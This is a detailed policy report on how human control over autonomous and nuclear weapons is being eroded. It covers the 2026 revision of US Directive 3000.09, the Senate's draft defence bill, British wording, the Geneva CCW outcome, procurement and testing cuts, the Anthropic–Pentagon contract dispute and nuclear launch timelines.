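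People who know the directive disagree about how worrying the rewrite is. Senator Gallego asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new edition would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He warned that adversaries might provoke accidents involving hastily fielded weapons, because an accident could cause the United States to lose access to foreign bases. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because that edition was drafted to adapt to new technology and he expected the military to insist on weapons that work. But a reliable weapon can still fire without anyone's approval, so his reasoning addresses accidents better than it addresses human control. Horowitz also saw an opportunity for Congress to write the human role into law.

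The annual review may matter more in the long run than this year's text. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Ten years passed between the first and second editions, so lawyers and campaigners could prepare for each revision. Annual editions will give observers more dated texts to compare, but each change will probably be smaller. If a rule went from "must approve" to "must confirm", then to "must supervise", and finally to "should supervise", each comparison with the previous year would show one changed word, and only a comparison of the first and last editions would show that the approval requirement had gone. Observers should therefore compare each new edition with the 2012 and 2023 texts as well as with its predecessor.

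Vincent reports that a 30 November memo on plans for the new Autonomous Warfare Command set deadlines for issuing guidance on robotics careers, talking with Congress about the command's authorities and nominating a commander. None of the deadlines she lists concerns who may approve an engagement.

### The Senate's draft bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require the Pentagon to design and use weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association. The language came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of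 the technology.

Moving the standard from a directive into a statute would make it harder to change but would not make it clearer. The word "responsibility" adds little here, because a commander can be legally responsible for a shot he neither saw nor approved.

The list of required features would change more. Covered systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, give controllers adequate data, and keep records of what the system selected and why. The draft would therefore legally require a human who can supervise and intervene ("on the loop"), but not one who approves each engagement ("in the loop"). Read strictly, it might still be tougher than the directive, which allows a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch if senior officials approve it. A drone that hunts for targets after losing its radio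 link would be hard to reconcile with a duty to allow supervision and intervention. The Pentagon would presumably argue that the operator supervised the drone until the link failed, and a court or committee would have to decide whether that was enough.

The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If analysts could study it, they would learn of occasions when an operator stopped a bad shot, which case studies of disasters cannot show.

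As far as public evidence shows, the provisions are not yet law. In June the bill had not reached the Senate floor. After Hegseth announced his plans for a new command on 30 September, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that a related section, which would create a robotics command, existed only in the Senate's version and might not survive into the final bill. The committee's draft therefore shows what a bipartisan group of legislators would accept, but it does not change what the Pentagon may do.

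### From control to involvement in British policy

Between 2017 and 2022, the key term in British policy changed from "control" to "involvement". The Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft stated that the operation of British weapons would "always be under human control". The 2022 policy on AI in defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on the system beforehand.

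On the five questions, neither text specifies the person, and both rules are binding and apply to the present. The 2022 text is clearer about which steps it covers. But it replaces "always" with "context-appropriate", which works as an exception without a stated limit, and "control" with "involvement". A weapon that operators could not stop after setting its area, duration and target types might satisfy the 2022 wording, even though it would be out of the loop as this report uses the term.

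The 2022 policy looks considerably looser than the earlier promise that weapons would "always be under human control", but the new wording may only have reflected a practice that was already decades old. In 2017 British warships carried Phalanx, a gun that fires by itself once a sailor switches on its automatic mode, and nobody thought that the doctrine forbade it. "Human control" must therefore already have covered such weapons. If so, the older promise had protected less than it appeared to.

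The 2017 doctrine stated that Britain had no intention of developing armed autonomous aircraft, but it defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent". No weapon of the time came close to that, so the statement ruled out almost nothing that engineers could build. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 as out of step with those of other governments. When another Lords committee asked in 2023 for a working definition of autonomous weapons, the government declined to adopt one. The scope of the ministry's current disclaimer about fully autonomous weapons likewise depends on what "fully" means.

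In the summer of 2026, British officials were reportedly considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. The published 2022 policy does not contain that requirement, at least not in those words. Officials may have been discussing internal targeting rules, or the way ministers have described British practice. New internal rules could remove human approval of each target without changing the published policy, so someone watching only that policy could miss the change. The phrase "autonomous by default" in the slides for the Digital Targeting Web already fits within the 2022 wording.

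### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate" in Geneva

International wording on human control has advanced very little. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set out their agreement on human responsibility in a set of principles. In later drafts, the convention's expert group went further and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's final report contained "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The parties considered the report at their review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

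Judging by the published accounts of its outcome, the conference agreed no wording on human control. It agreed to a two-year process and argued mainly over what to call it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by a group that wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", then a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

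The five questions apply to very little of the agreed text. It requires an expert group to produce an instrument and recommend its legal form, but does not require any state to change how it uses weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, since the conference had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons but could have agreed to draft a much stronger one.

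The UN talks' failure to produce a binding agreement is weak evidence that human control is eroding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, so the final text shows what the most reluctant state would accept and reveals little about the others' positions. A government may also resist a treaty for reasons unrelated to its own weapons, such as doubts about whether rivals would comply. Each delegation's proposed amendments would be more informative, but the decisive meetings were held in private.

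### When the words and the practice part company

The American and British texts suggest checking any phrase about human control by asking what existing weapon or practice it would forbid. "A person must approve each engagement" forbids Phalanx in automatic mode, while "always under human control" apparently did not. If a phrase forbids nothing that a force already does or plans to do, adding or deleting it has no effect on human control.

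Changes in wording often follow changes in practice. The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from sudden attack, but the Navy had been using such weapons to fire automatically since about 1980. Observers can check whether a new rule describes existing practice by looking for equipment that already does what the rule permits. Even if it does, the rule may make the practice easier to extend, because an officer who wants the same permission for a new weapon can now cite it.

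Official wording can also conceal practice, intentionally or not. A defence official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive also covers weapons that need no operator once activated, so the claim makes sense only if "in the loop" includes the person who switched the weapon on. By that definition, a human was in the loop when a Patriot battery in automatic mode destroyed an American F/A-18 in 2003. Officials could truthfully repeat the claim even after every crew had stopped approving engagements.

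Erosion of human control is hardest to observe when the standard is flexible and its wording never changes. Suppose a force adopts "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its air-defence crews approve 95 of every 100 engagements. Over five years, cheap drones arrive in larger numbers, and the force decides for one type of target after another that automatic fire is appropriate. By the end, crews approve 10 in 100. Each decision complied with the unchanged text, because what is "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, and those changed. If the rule had been that a person must approve each engagement, the force would have had to amend, waive or break it, leaving evidence that an outsider could find.

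Defenders of flexible wording reasonably argue that no single fixed rule suits both a ship under missile attack and a gun on a city street. Commanders would soon ignore a rule that got their crews killed.

But a general standard can stay flexible if the force also records what it means for each weapon. For a battery, the record would briefly state which targets it may engage automatically, where and for how long, and who decided this. The officials who review new weapons under the directive presumably already have to make a similar judgement. If a legislative committee received these records each year, in secret if necessary, it could see whether the targets covered by "appropriate" had changed from missiles to drones to crewed aircraft while the directive's wording stayed the same.

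## Purchasing requirements and weakened review

Purchasing documents are often more specific than doctrine because companies need to know what to build and how to price it. A military can leave a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined in its doctrine for years. Purchasing documents are also dated, and some appear years before any crew receives the weapon, which gives legislators time to ask questions. Officials later test the weapon and decide whether to approve it, and outsiders can watch whether those officials keep the staff and authority to refuse.

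### The papers behind a weapon

The table lists the main documents in an American weapons purchase and the kind of requirement in each that would suggest a smaller human role.

| Stage | Main document | What would point to a smaller human role | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Justification sent to Congress | Money for recognising targets without a data link | Mostly |
| Solicitation | Notice and statement of work for bidders | Firing listed among the tasks to automate | Often |
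| Contract | Specification, acceptance tests, terms of use | Payment for an attack that no operator confirms | Rarely |
| Test | Test plan and report | Trials in which nobody can stop the attack | In summary |
| Senior review | Approval, exemption or waiver | A finding that the weapon selects its own targets | Almost never |
| Fielding | Manual, training course, standing orders | Automatic fire as the setting at start-up | Sometimes |

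The requirement most likely to mislead is that a weapon must work without a data link. An army might sensibly ask for an attack drone that can complete its mission after losing contact with its operator, because the enemy jams radio links. One company offers a drone that steers itself to a particular truck the operator has marked on a screen. If the link fails 2 km from the target and the drone flies at 40 m/s, nobody can stop it for the last 50 seconds, but a person has approved the attack on that truck. Another company offers a drone that searches a 5 km by 5 km square for half an hour and attacks anything resembling a truck. Both drones meet the requirement, but only the second attacks targets that no person has approved. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know whether the operator must choose the target before contact fails, and how long and how widely the drone may search afterwards.

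A specification that doesn't mention human confirmation is weak evidence of eroding control, since the confirmation requirement may be in a classified annex or the buyer may take it for granted. A requirement to engage without confirmation is a much clearer sign, although it may cover only incoming missiles. A specification can also set a minimum number of drones per operator, which is ambiguous in the same ways as any other ratio of drones to operators.

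Some purchases don't produce all of these documents. The Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most normal procurement rules, and it sometimes sends the solicitation only to members of an industry consortium. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that federal agencies used a range of approaches to buy AI through fiscal year 2025. An outsider who searches only the standard procurement notices will miss some of those purchases.

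### What a budget shows

Budgets are the easiest of these papers to find but the least informative about who decides to fire. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, which can include drones whose crews approve every strike. About $1.2 billion, or 9%, was for software and other technology that lets different systems work together, which could affect human control more than all the aircraft. The request for fiscal year 2027 was far larger, reportedly more than $50 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

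Most of the money goes to hardware, but whether a person must approve an attack often depends on a setting. In an invented example, an army spends $500 million on 10,000 drones at $50,000 each, all of which need an operator's approval to attack. A $2 million software update later removes that step. Spending would rise sharply when the army bought the drones, even though human control hadn't changed, and would barely register the update that removed it. Under Replicator, a programme announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years, the Pentagon bought the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a video feed and can call off the attack.

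The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has no published budget of its own. Vincent reports that Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, was to give the services direction on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026, discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command's approved mission is to quickly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment worth more than the drones it loses.

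The command's proposed powers matter more to human control than its mission statement. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", including some over purchasing. In America the services normally buy weapons and the combatant commands fight with them, though Special Operations Command does both. If the new command does both too, the headquarters that wants a weapon quickly could also write its requirements and sign the contract. That would remove a slow and sometimes pointless negotiation between buyer and user, but also an organisation that might have objected. The memo adds that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so some of this could happen without a new law.

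The career guidance for robotics specialists may be the first useful evidence of who, if anyone, will approve attacks. If their course is mostly about telling targets from civilians, the specialists will presumably approve them. If it instead covers launching, repairing and recovering drones, either someone else will have to approve attacks or no one will.

### The ATLAS solicitation

In February 2019 the US Army invited companies to a meeting at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, about the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), a system for ground combat vehicles. According to Inside Defense, the notice sought ideas in computer vision, AI and machine learning. In a passage quoted by Defense Daily, the Army wanted "autonomous target acquisition technology" joined to fire control, so that vehicles could "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3x faster than the current manual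 process."

Software can acquire and identify targets while a person still approves each shot. The word "engage" in the Army's requirement caused alarm because it means firing, and the sentence did not mention the gunner. Quartz, a business news site, reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines, and other outlets followed. Army engineers then told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the software would find possible targets and aim the gun at them, but the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a switch.

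In March the Army added a paragraph to the notice. It stated that autonomous and semi-autonomous functions remained subject to Directive 3000.09, that the notice reflected no change in policy, and that the Army would check the project's use of AI against the department's legal and ethical standards.

The directive has never required a human in the loop, so the amendment did not oblige any bidder to include a gunner's approval, though it reassured people who thought the directive had this requirement. The engineers' assurance about the switch was much stronger, but they gave it in an interview and the Army did not write it into the notice. The amendment also kept the demand for a process three times faster.

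That demand for a process three times as fast could put pressure on the gunner even if he kept his switch. If he takes as long as before to judge the target, his judgement can take up at most a third of the current time, even if software does everything else instantly. Suppose an engagement now takes 12 seconds, so the new one may take 4. If the gunner's judgement takes 3 seconds, the software has one second for everything else. If it takes 5, no software can meet the requirement unless he judges faster or the clock stops before he begins. Nobody has published how the Army divided the time, and a bidder would have needed to ask.

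On public evidence, ATLAS was a false alarm. More than seven years later, nothing published shows that it led American armoured vehicles to fire without a gunner's decision, and later Army descriptions replaced "Automated" in the name with "Aided". The reaction was still useful because it led engineers to describe the gunner's role in public. It may also have taught officials that they can easily end an argument by adding a paragraph that cites the directive. Someone who finds that paragraph in a new solicitation still needs to find out who must press which control before the weapon fires.

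### Anthropic's contract limits

Outsiders seldom see a signed contract, so a public dispute over one is unusually informative. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did not allow the Pentagon to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites Al Jazeera in reporting that in February 2026 the company rejected a request from Hegseth to remove those limits. On 3 March, Hegseth excluded the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws.

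Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models are not reliable enough to control weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using models this way but would not let a supplier restrict lawful military operations. In court, it added that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

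Courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was invalid under its statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law at issue, a 2018 act on supply-chain security, required only that Hegseth's judgement be reasonable. The majority cited one agency where Claude would not answer researchers, and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. It held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the act required malice, as the California court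 had found the other law did.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 10 November, when a think tank aligned with President Trump urged the court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). No decision seems to have followed by early December, so the exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

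Neither court ruled on whether a person must approve an attack. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would sooner lose a supplier than accept a contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons. It may have wanted to keep the option of building them, or it may have objected to a supplier having a veto on any subject. There is good evidence for the second motive. A Pentagon AI strategy of January 2026, a month before the quarrel became public, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the department did not adopt the same limit as its own policy, which it could have done if the supplier's veto had been its only objection. This is weak evidence for the first motive.

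The effect of a limit depends on its wording. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time, published a clause under which its system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Department policy allows some weapons to fire without human approval, so the clause may add little to existing prohibitions. Anthropic's limit did not depend on department policy, but it was also narrow. A model that only suggests targets to a headquarters is not an autonomous weapon on most definitions, however quickly people approve its suggestions.

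A supplier also can't object to a customer breaking a limit unless it finds out, which is hard when the customer runs the software on a classified network. For these reasons, limits on use are weaker evidence than payment terms. A ban shows what the supplier refuses to permit, and the lack of one may mean only that nobody thought to include it. If a company gets paid when its drone finds and destroys a target that no operator has confirmed, the buyer wants that function. A legislative committee could request the acceptance tests, which contain this information, without requesting the software.

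### The senior review and how a weapon can avoid it

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve the weapon again before it reaches troops, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

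Reviewers check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the weapon. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. By the second review, tests under realistic conditions should have shown that it meets this requirement. For the drone that searches 25 square kilometres, reviewers could then ask why it searches for half an hour and what else in that area looks like a truck.

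Besides supervised defensive weapons, the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Whether a weapon is reviewed can therefore depend on how it is classified. If a programme office says its drone attacks only targets an operator has selected, the three officials may never see it. A later update that lets the drone search for targets on its own should trigger the review, but only if somebody notices that the drone's category has changed.

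The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress whenever the deputy defence secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the defence secretary must send the congressional defence committees the rationale for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration within 30 days of the waiver. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the annual report that an earlier law requires until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

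No waiver notice appears to be public. The deputy secretary may have issued no waivers, or the committees may have received notices and not released them, since the law does not require publication. Waivers may also have been unnecessary, because exempt weapons do not go through the review.

The law covers waivers under "any successor directive", so the duty to notify would still apply if Directive 3000.09 were reissued. But if a new edition abolished the senior review, there would be no waivers to report. A separate law requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of changes to the directive, so they at least should learn that the review had been abolished.

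The most useful figures would be annual counts of weapons approved, refused, exempted and waived. Suppose officials review six weapons and exempt two in one year, then review none and exempt twelve three years later. The change might reflect a run of purchases for air defence, or programme offices might have learned to describe their weapons in ways that qualify for exemption. A committee could find out by reading the twelve exemptions. The counts need not reveal any weapon's identity or capabilities, so there is little reason to keep them secret.

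### Ten AI projects and an understaffed office

Below the senior review, the Pentagon checks AI through a wider system it calls Responsible AI. In a report published on 14 October 2026, the watchdog GAO describes this as the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, with the aim of speeding its adoption. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command among them. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents, so the answers do not all concern weapons.

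KJZZ describes four projects' requirements as not aligned with the department's tenets, whereas EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that none of their requirements matched the tenets. Under the second wording, the projects may have had no requirements on the subject, which would be less worrying than requirements that conflict with the tenets. It would still be a problem, because a manufacturer has little reason to build a safeguard that the buyer did not order.

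Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and the other three did not know. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations and four had not. The six may well be the more careful teams, since a project may have no identified risks because nobody has examined it closely. Every respondent had taken at least one step towards governing the project, and nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance.

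GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 projects by February 2026 and probably had more. The respondents also answered between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy that called for an "AI-first" force, so the survey can't show whether that strategy weakened anything. A second survey with the same questions would be much more useful than the first, because its answers could be compared with these.

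A council that coordinates the department's Responsible AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that time. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still unfinished in April 2026. The central Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts and was unlikely to hire anyone while its parent office was being reorganised. That office used to report to the deputy defence secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported one level lower, to the under secretary for research and engineering.

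Some of this evidence describes a check that never reached its planned strength rather than one that shrank, because the figures do not show that all ten of the division's posts were ever filled. The loss of direct access to the deputy secretary is a clearer decline. The division can give guidance but cannot block a weapon, so filling all ten posts would not by itself keep a person in the loop.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

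Britain has a smaller body with a similar weakness. The Ministry of Defence set up an AI ethics advisory panel in 2021, with members from outside the ministry, but the panel has reportedly not met since December 2025. It could advise on a programme but not stop it. Still, the ministry's policy lets officials decide what "context-appropriate" human involvement means for each weapon, and the panel was one of the few places where someone outside the chain of command could question their decision. The ministry has been buying the Digital Targeting Web while the panel has not been meeting, so the panel has presumably had no collective say on the programme where its advice would matter most.

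### When faster review means less scrutiny

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because the services were judging the weapons they wanted to buy. The office oversees realistic trials and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to about 45. His memo called the eliminated functions redundant or not required by law, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Critics replied that the office would be able to examine fewer programmes just as the department was buying more weapons that depend on AI.

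The cut came in a year when the Pentagon lost about 10% of its civilian workforce. Lyskawa (2026), in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*, reports that the department did not consistently analyse how those losses affected readiness and effectiveness. That finding covers the whole department, so the test office may have planned its own reduction more carefully.

Hegseth could be right about duplication. If an Army team runs 300 trials of a drone and a second office spends four months reanalysing the same data, dropping the second analysis might lose very little. Dropping the second office's work would lose more if that office ran its own trials, because fewer trials leave more uncertainty about how often the weapon makes mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, a weapon that completes n independent trials without a mistaken attack could still have a true error rate as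 high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is 1% after 300 such trials and 5% after 60. Over 200 real engagements, those rates would mean about two and ten mistaken attacks respectively.

The rule also depends on the trials resembling combat. Suppose the Army's 60 trials took place in clear weather with a working data link, while the test office's 240 included jamming, decoys and civilian traffic. Cutting the office would then remove most of the evidence about what the drone does when its operator can't help. Simulation can supply thousands of cheap trials, but only of situations someone thought to include. To reveal the failure that occurred in 2003, an earlier simulation of Patriot would have had to include a friendly aircraft with failed identification equipment flying towards a battery that was missing its radios.

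Faster review also has benefits. In Ukraine, manufacturers change drone software within weeks as enemy jamming changes, so a drone would no longer work by the time a year-long review approved it. Reusing old test results is reasonable if an update only corrects the navigation, but not if it adds a new class of target or lets the drone attack without human confirmation, because the old tests didn't cover those functions.

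The length of a review is therefore a poor measure of its quality. A fall from twelve months to three could mean that officials stopped reading each other's reports, or that they stopped testing with the link cut. An outsider would learn more from the number of separate trials, the conditions they covered and how often reviewers sent a weapon back. The test office publishes an annual report that lists the programmes it oversees, so anyone can check whether autonomous weapons are dropping off the list. The public version seldom shows whether anyone fixed the faults that testers found. Testers found that Patriot misclassified tracks, for example, but nobody properly fixed the problem before 2003.

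## Signs in nuclear warning and launch authority

Outsiders can read some of the documents about attack drones, but very few about the systems that would warn a president of a nuclear attack. They know much more about the chain of decisions, because former officers have described it.

Observers have to judge human control of nuclear weapons from standing orders, equipment and official promises, and governments keep most of the orders and equipment secret. With conventional weapons, an observer can date a shift by the first attack made without the approval a force used to require. The equivalent evidence for nuclear weapons would be a nuclear attack, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

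### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes minute by minute how the United States would respond to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair had served as a launch officer for American land-based missiles. The two most important headquarters early in the response are NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces.

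| Minutes after the Russian launch | What people decide | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing | A satellite detects the hot exhaust and sends the data to the warning centres |
| 1–4 | Warning teams rate their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | Process and display the tracks |
| 4–9 | Officers call the president and his advisers if confidence is medium or high | Connect the conference |
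| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the options and recommends one | Display the attack |
| 10–17 | The president chooses | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and computers predict where they will land |
| 17–20 | The Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity and sends the order | Transmit it |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order's codes and unlock the missiles | Load the chosen targets |
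| 22–27 | Nothing | American missiles leave their silos in a programmed sequence |
| 27–30 | | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president is in the loop because no missile leaves its silo without his order. His advisers can object to the order but can't veto it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that they have to transmit it and carry it out. General John Hyten, when he ran Strategic Command, described his job as giving advice. Lewis adds in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm proves false.

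As with an air-defence crew, the president has only the time the other steps leave him to decide. Blair's timetable leaves him seven minutes. In a 2017 article in The Japan Times, Blair put the limit at ten, while Lewis allows two or three at best because he expects ruling out a false alarm to take up more of the half hour. None of these figures was measured in a real attack. A missile from a submarine near the coast could hit American territory in about 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. In Blair's timetable, the steps before the president deliberates take ten minutes and the steps from his order to the first launch take five, so he would have no time to deliberate if the launch had to come before such a missile landed.

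Much of this pressure comes from a policy choice. The president has to hurry only if he wants to fire the land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them. In the same timetable, American submarines start to fire between minutes 35 and 40, after the first explosions. Launching on warning became part of American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents. A president who gave up that option could wait for proof of an attack, which would give him far more extra time than any improvement in software could.

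### What erosion would look like in this chain

The warning teams have about three minutes to say how confident they are. If software supplies a rating and the teams normally accept it, humans exercise less judgement at the start of the process, even though the president still makes the final decision.

Parts of such software exist. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to merge radar, satellite and intelligence data on missile threats. The software should show results within five seconds and produce scored alerts for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows",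 according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The article doesn't describe it as a nuclear system, and it could be used largely against the kinds of missile that Patriot defends against.

Software this fast could give the warning teams or the president more time, as it can for an air-defence crew. If the assessment took one minute instead of three and the rest of the chain stayed the same, Lewis's two or three minutes would become four or five. As with the Digital Targeting Web, the important setting is what the software does when nobody answers. If it automatically sends its score to the conference at minute 4, the team can only veto the score.

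A more accurate filter would help, but perhaps less than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system raises one false alarm a year, that the chance of a real attack in a year is one in 1,000, and that the system would certainly detect it. About one alarm in 1,000 is then real. If a better filter cuts false alarms to one every ten years, about one in 100 is real. Nearly all alarms are still false, and officers who see one only once a decade may find it harder to doubt. But in a year of crisis, when the chance of an attack is one in ten, an alarm from the system with the better filter would be real about half the time.

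The difference between 1% and 50% comes entirely from the political situation, which the sensors don't measure. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge them. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely report five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he didn't believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

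Software could also make it harder to check satellite warnings against radar. In Blair's timetable, the first briefing comes at minute 9 or 10, before the ground radars confirm the attack. The radars are valuable because sunlight on a cloud doesn't trigger false alarms in them. A program that merges satellite and radar data into one score may be right more often, but an officer who sees only the score can't tell when the two sources disagree. AI could instead help protect this check. Agahi suggests using it to detect odd sensor readings that point to faulty equipment, which has caused several nuclear false alarms.

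The conference can shrink without any new rule. Blair writes that about a dozen senior officials and commanders should join but sometimes fail to get on the line in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command may also ring the president directly, including on his mobile phone. Attendance at exercises would therefore be a better measure of who takes part than the official list. Congress has worried about how little time the president has to decide, and its defence act for fiscal year 2019 called for a study of ways to lengthen it. The resulting study was Chambers, Warden and colleagues' *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

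The number of advisers can be a misleading sign, though, because none of them can stop an order. The warning teams and their commanders are best placed to stop a false alarm, because the president hears of it only if they report medium or high confidence. A cut in those teams would be more worrying than an adviser's absence from the conference. Errors can also occur after the president's part is over. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

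### Eisenhower's advance authority

An attack on Washington could kill the president before he gave any order. President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with that danger by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001) writes that he began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending American airspace. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions that let top commanders respond to an attack under specified emergency conditions, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

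One condition, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, was that "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and the Pentagon's leaders. Radio links of the period failed even in ordinary weather. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific at the time, later wrote that the headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days, and that its commander had passed the authority further down. If he was right, a condition that seems meant for the aftermath of an attack was partly met on most ordinary days.

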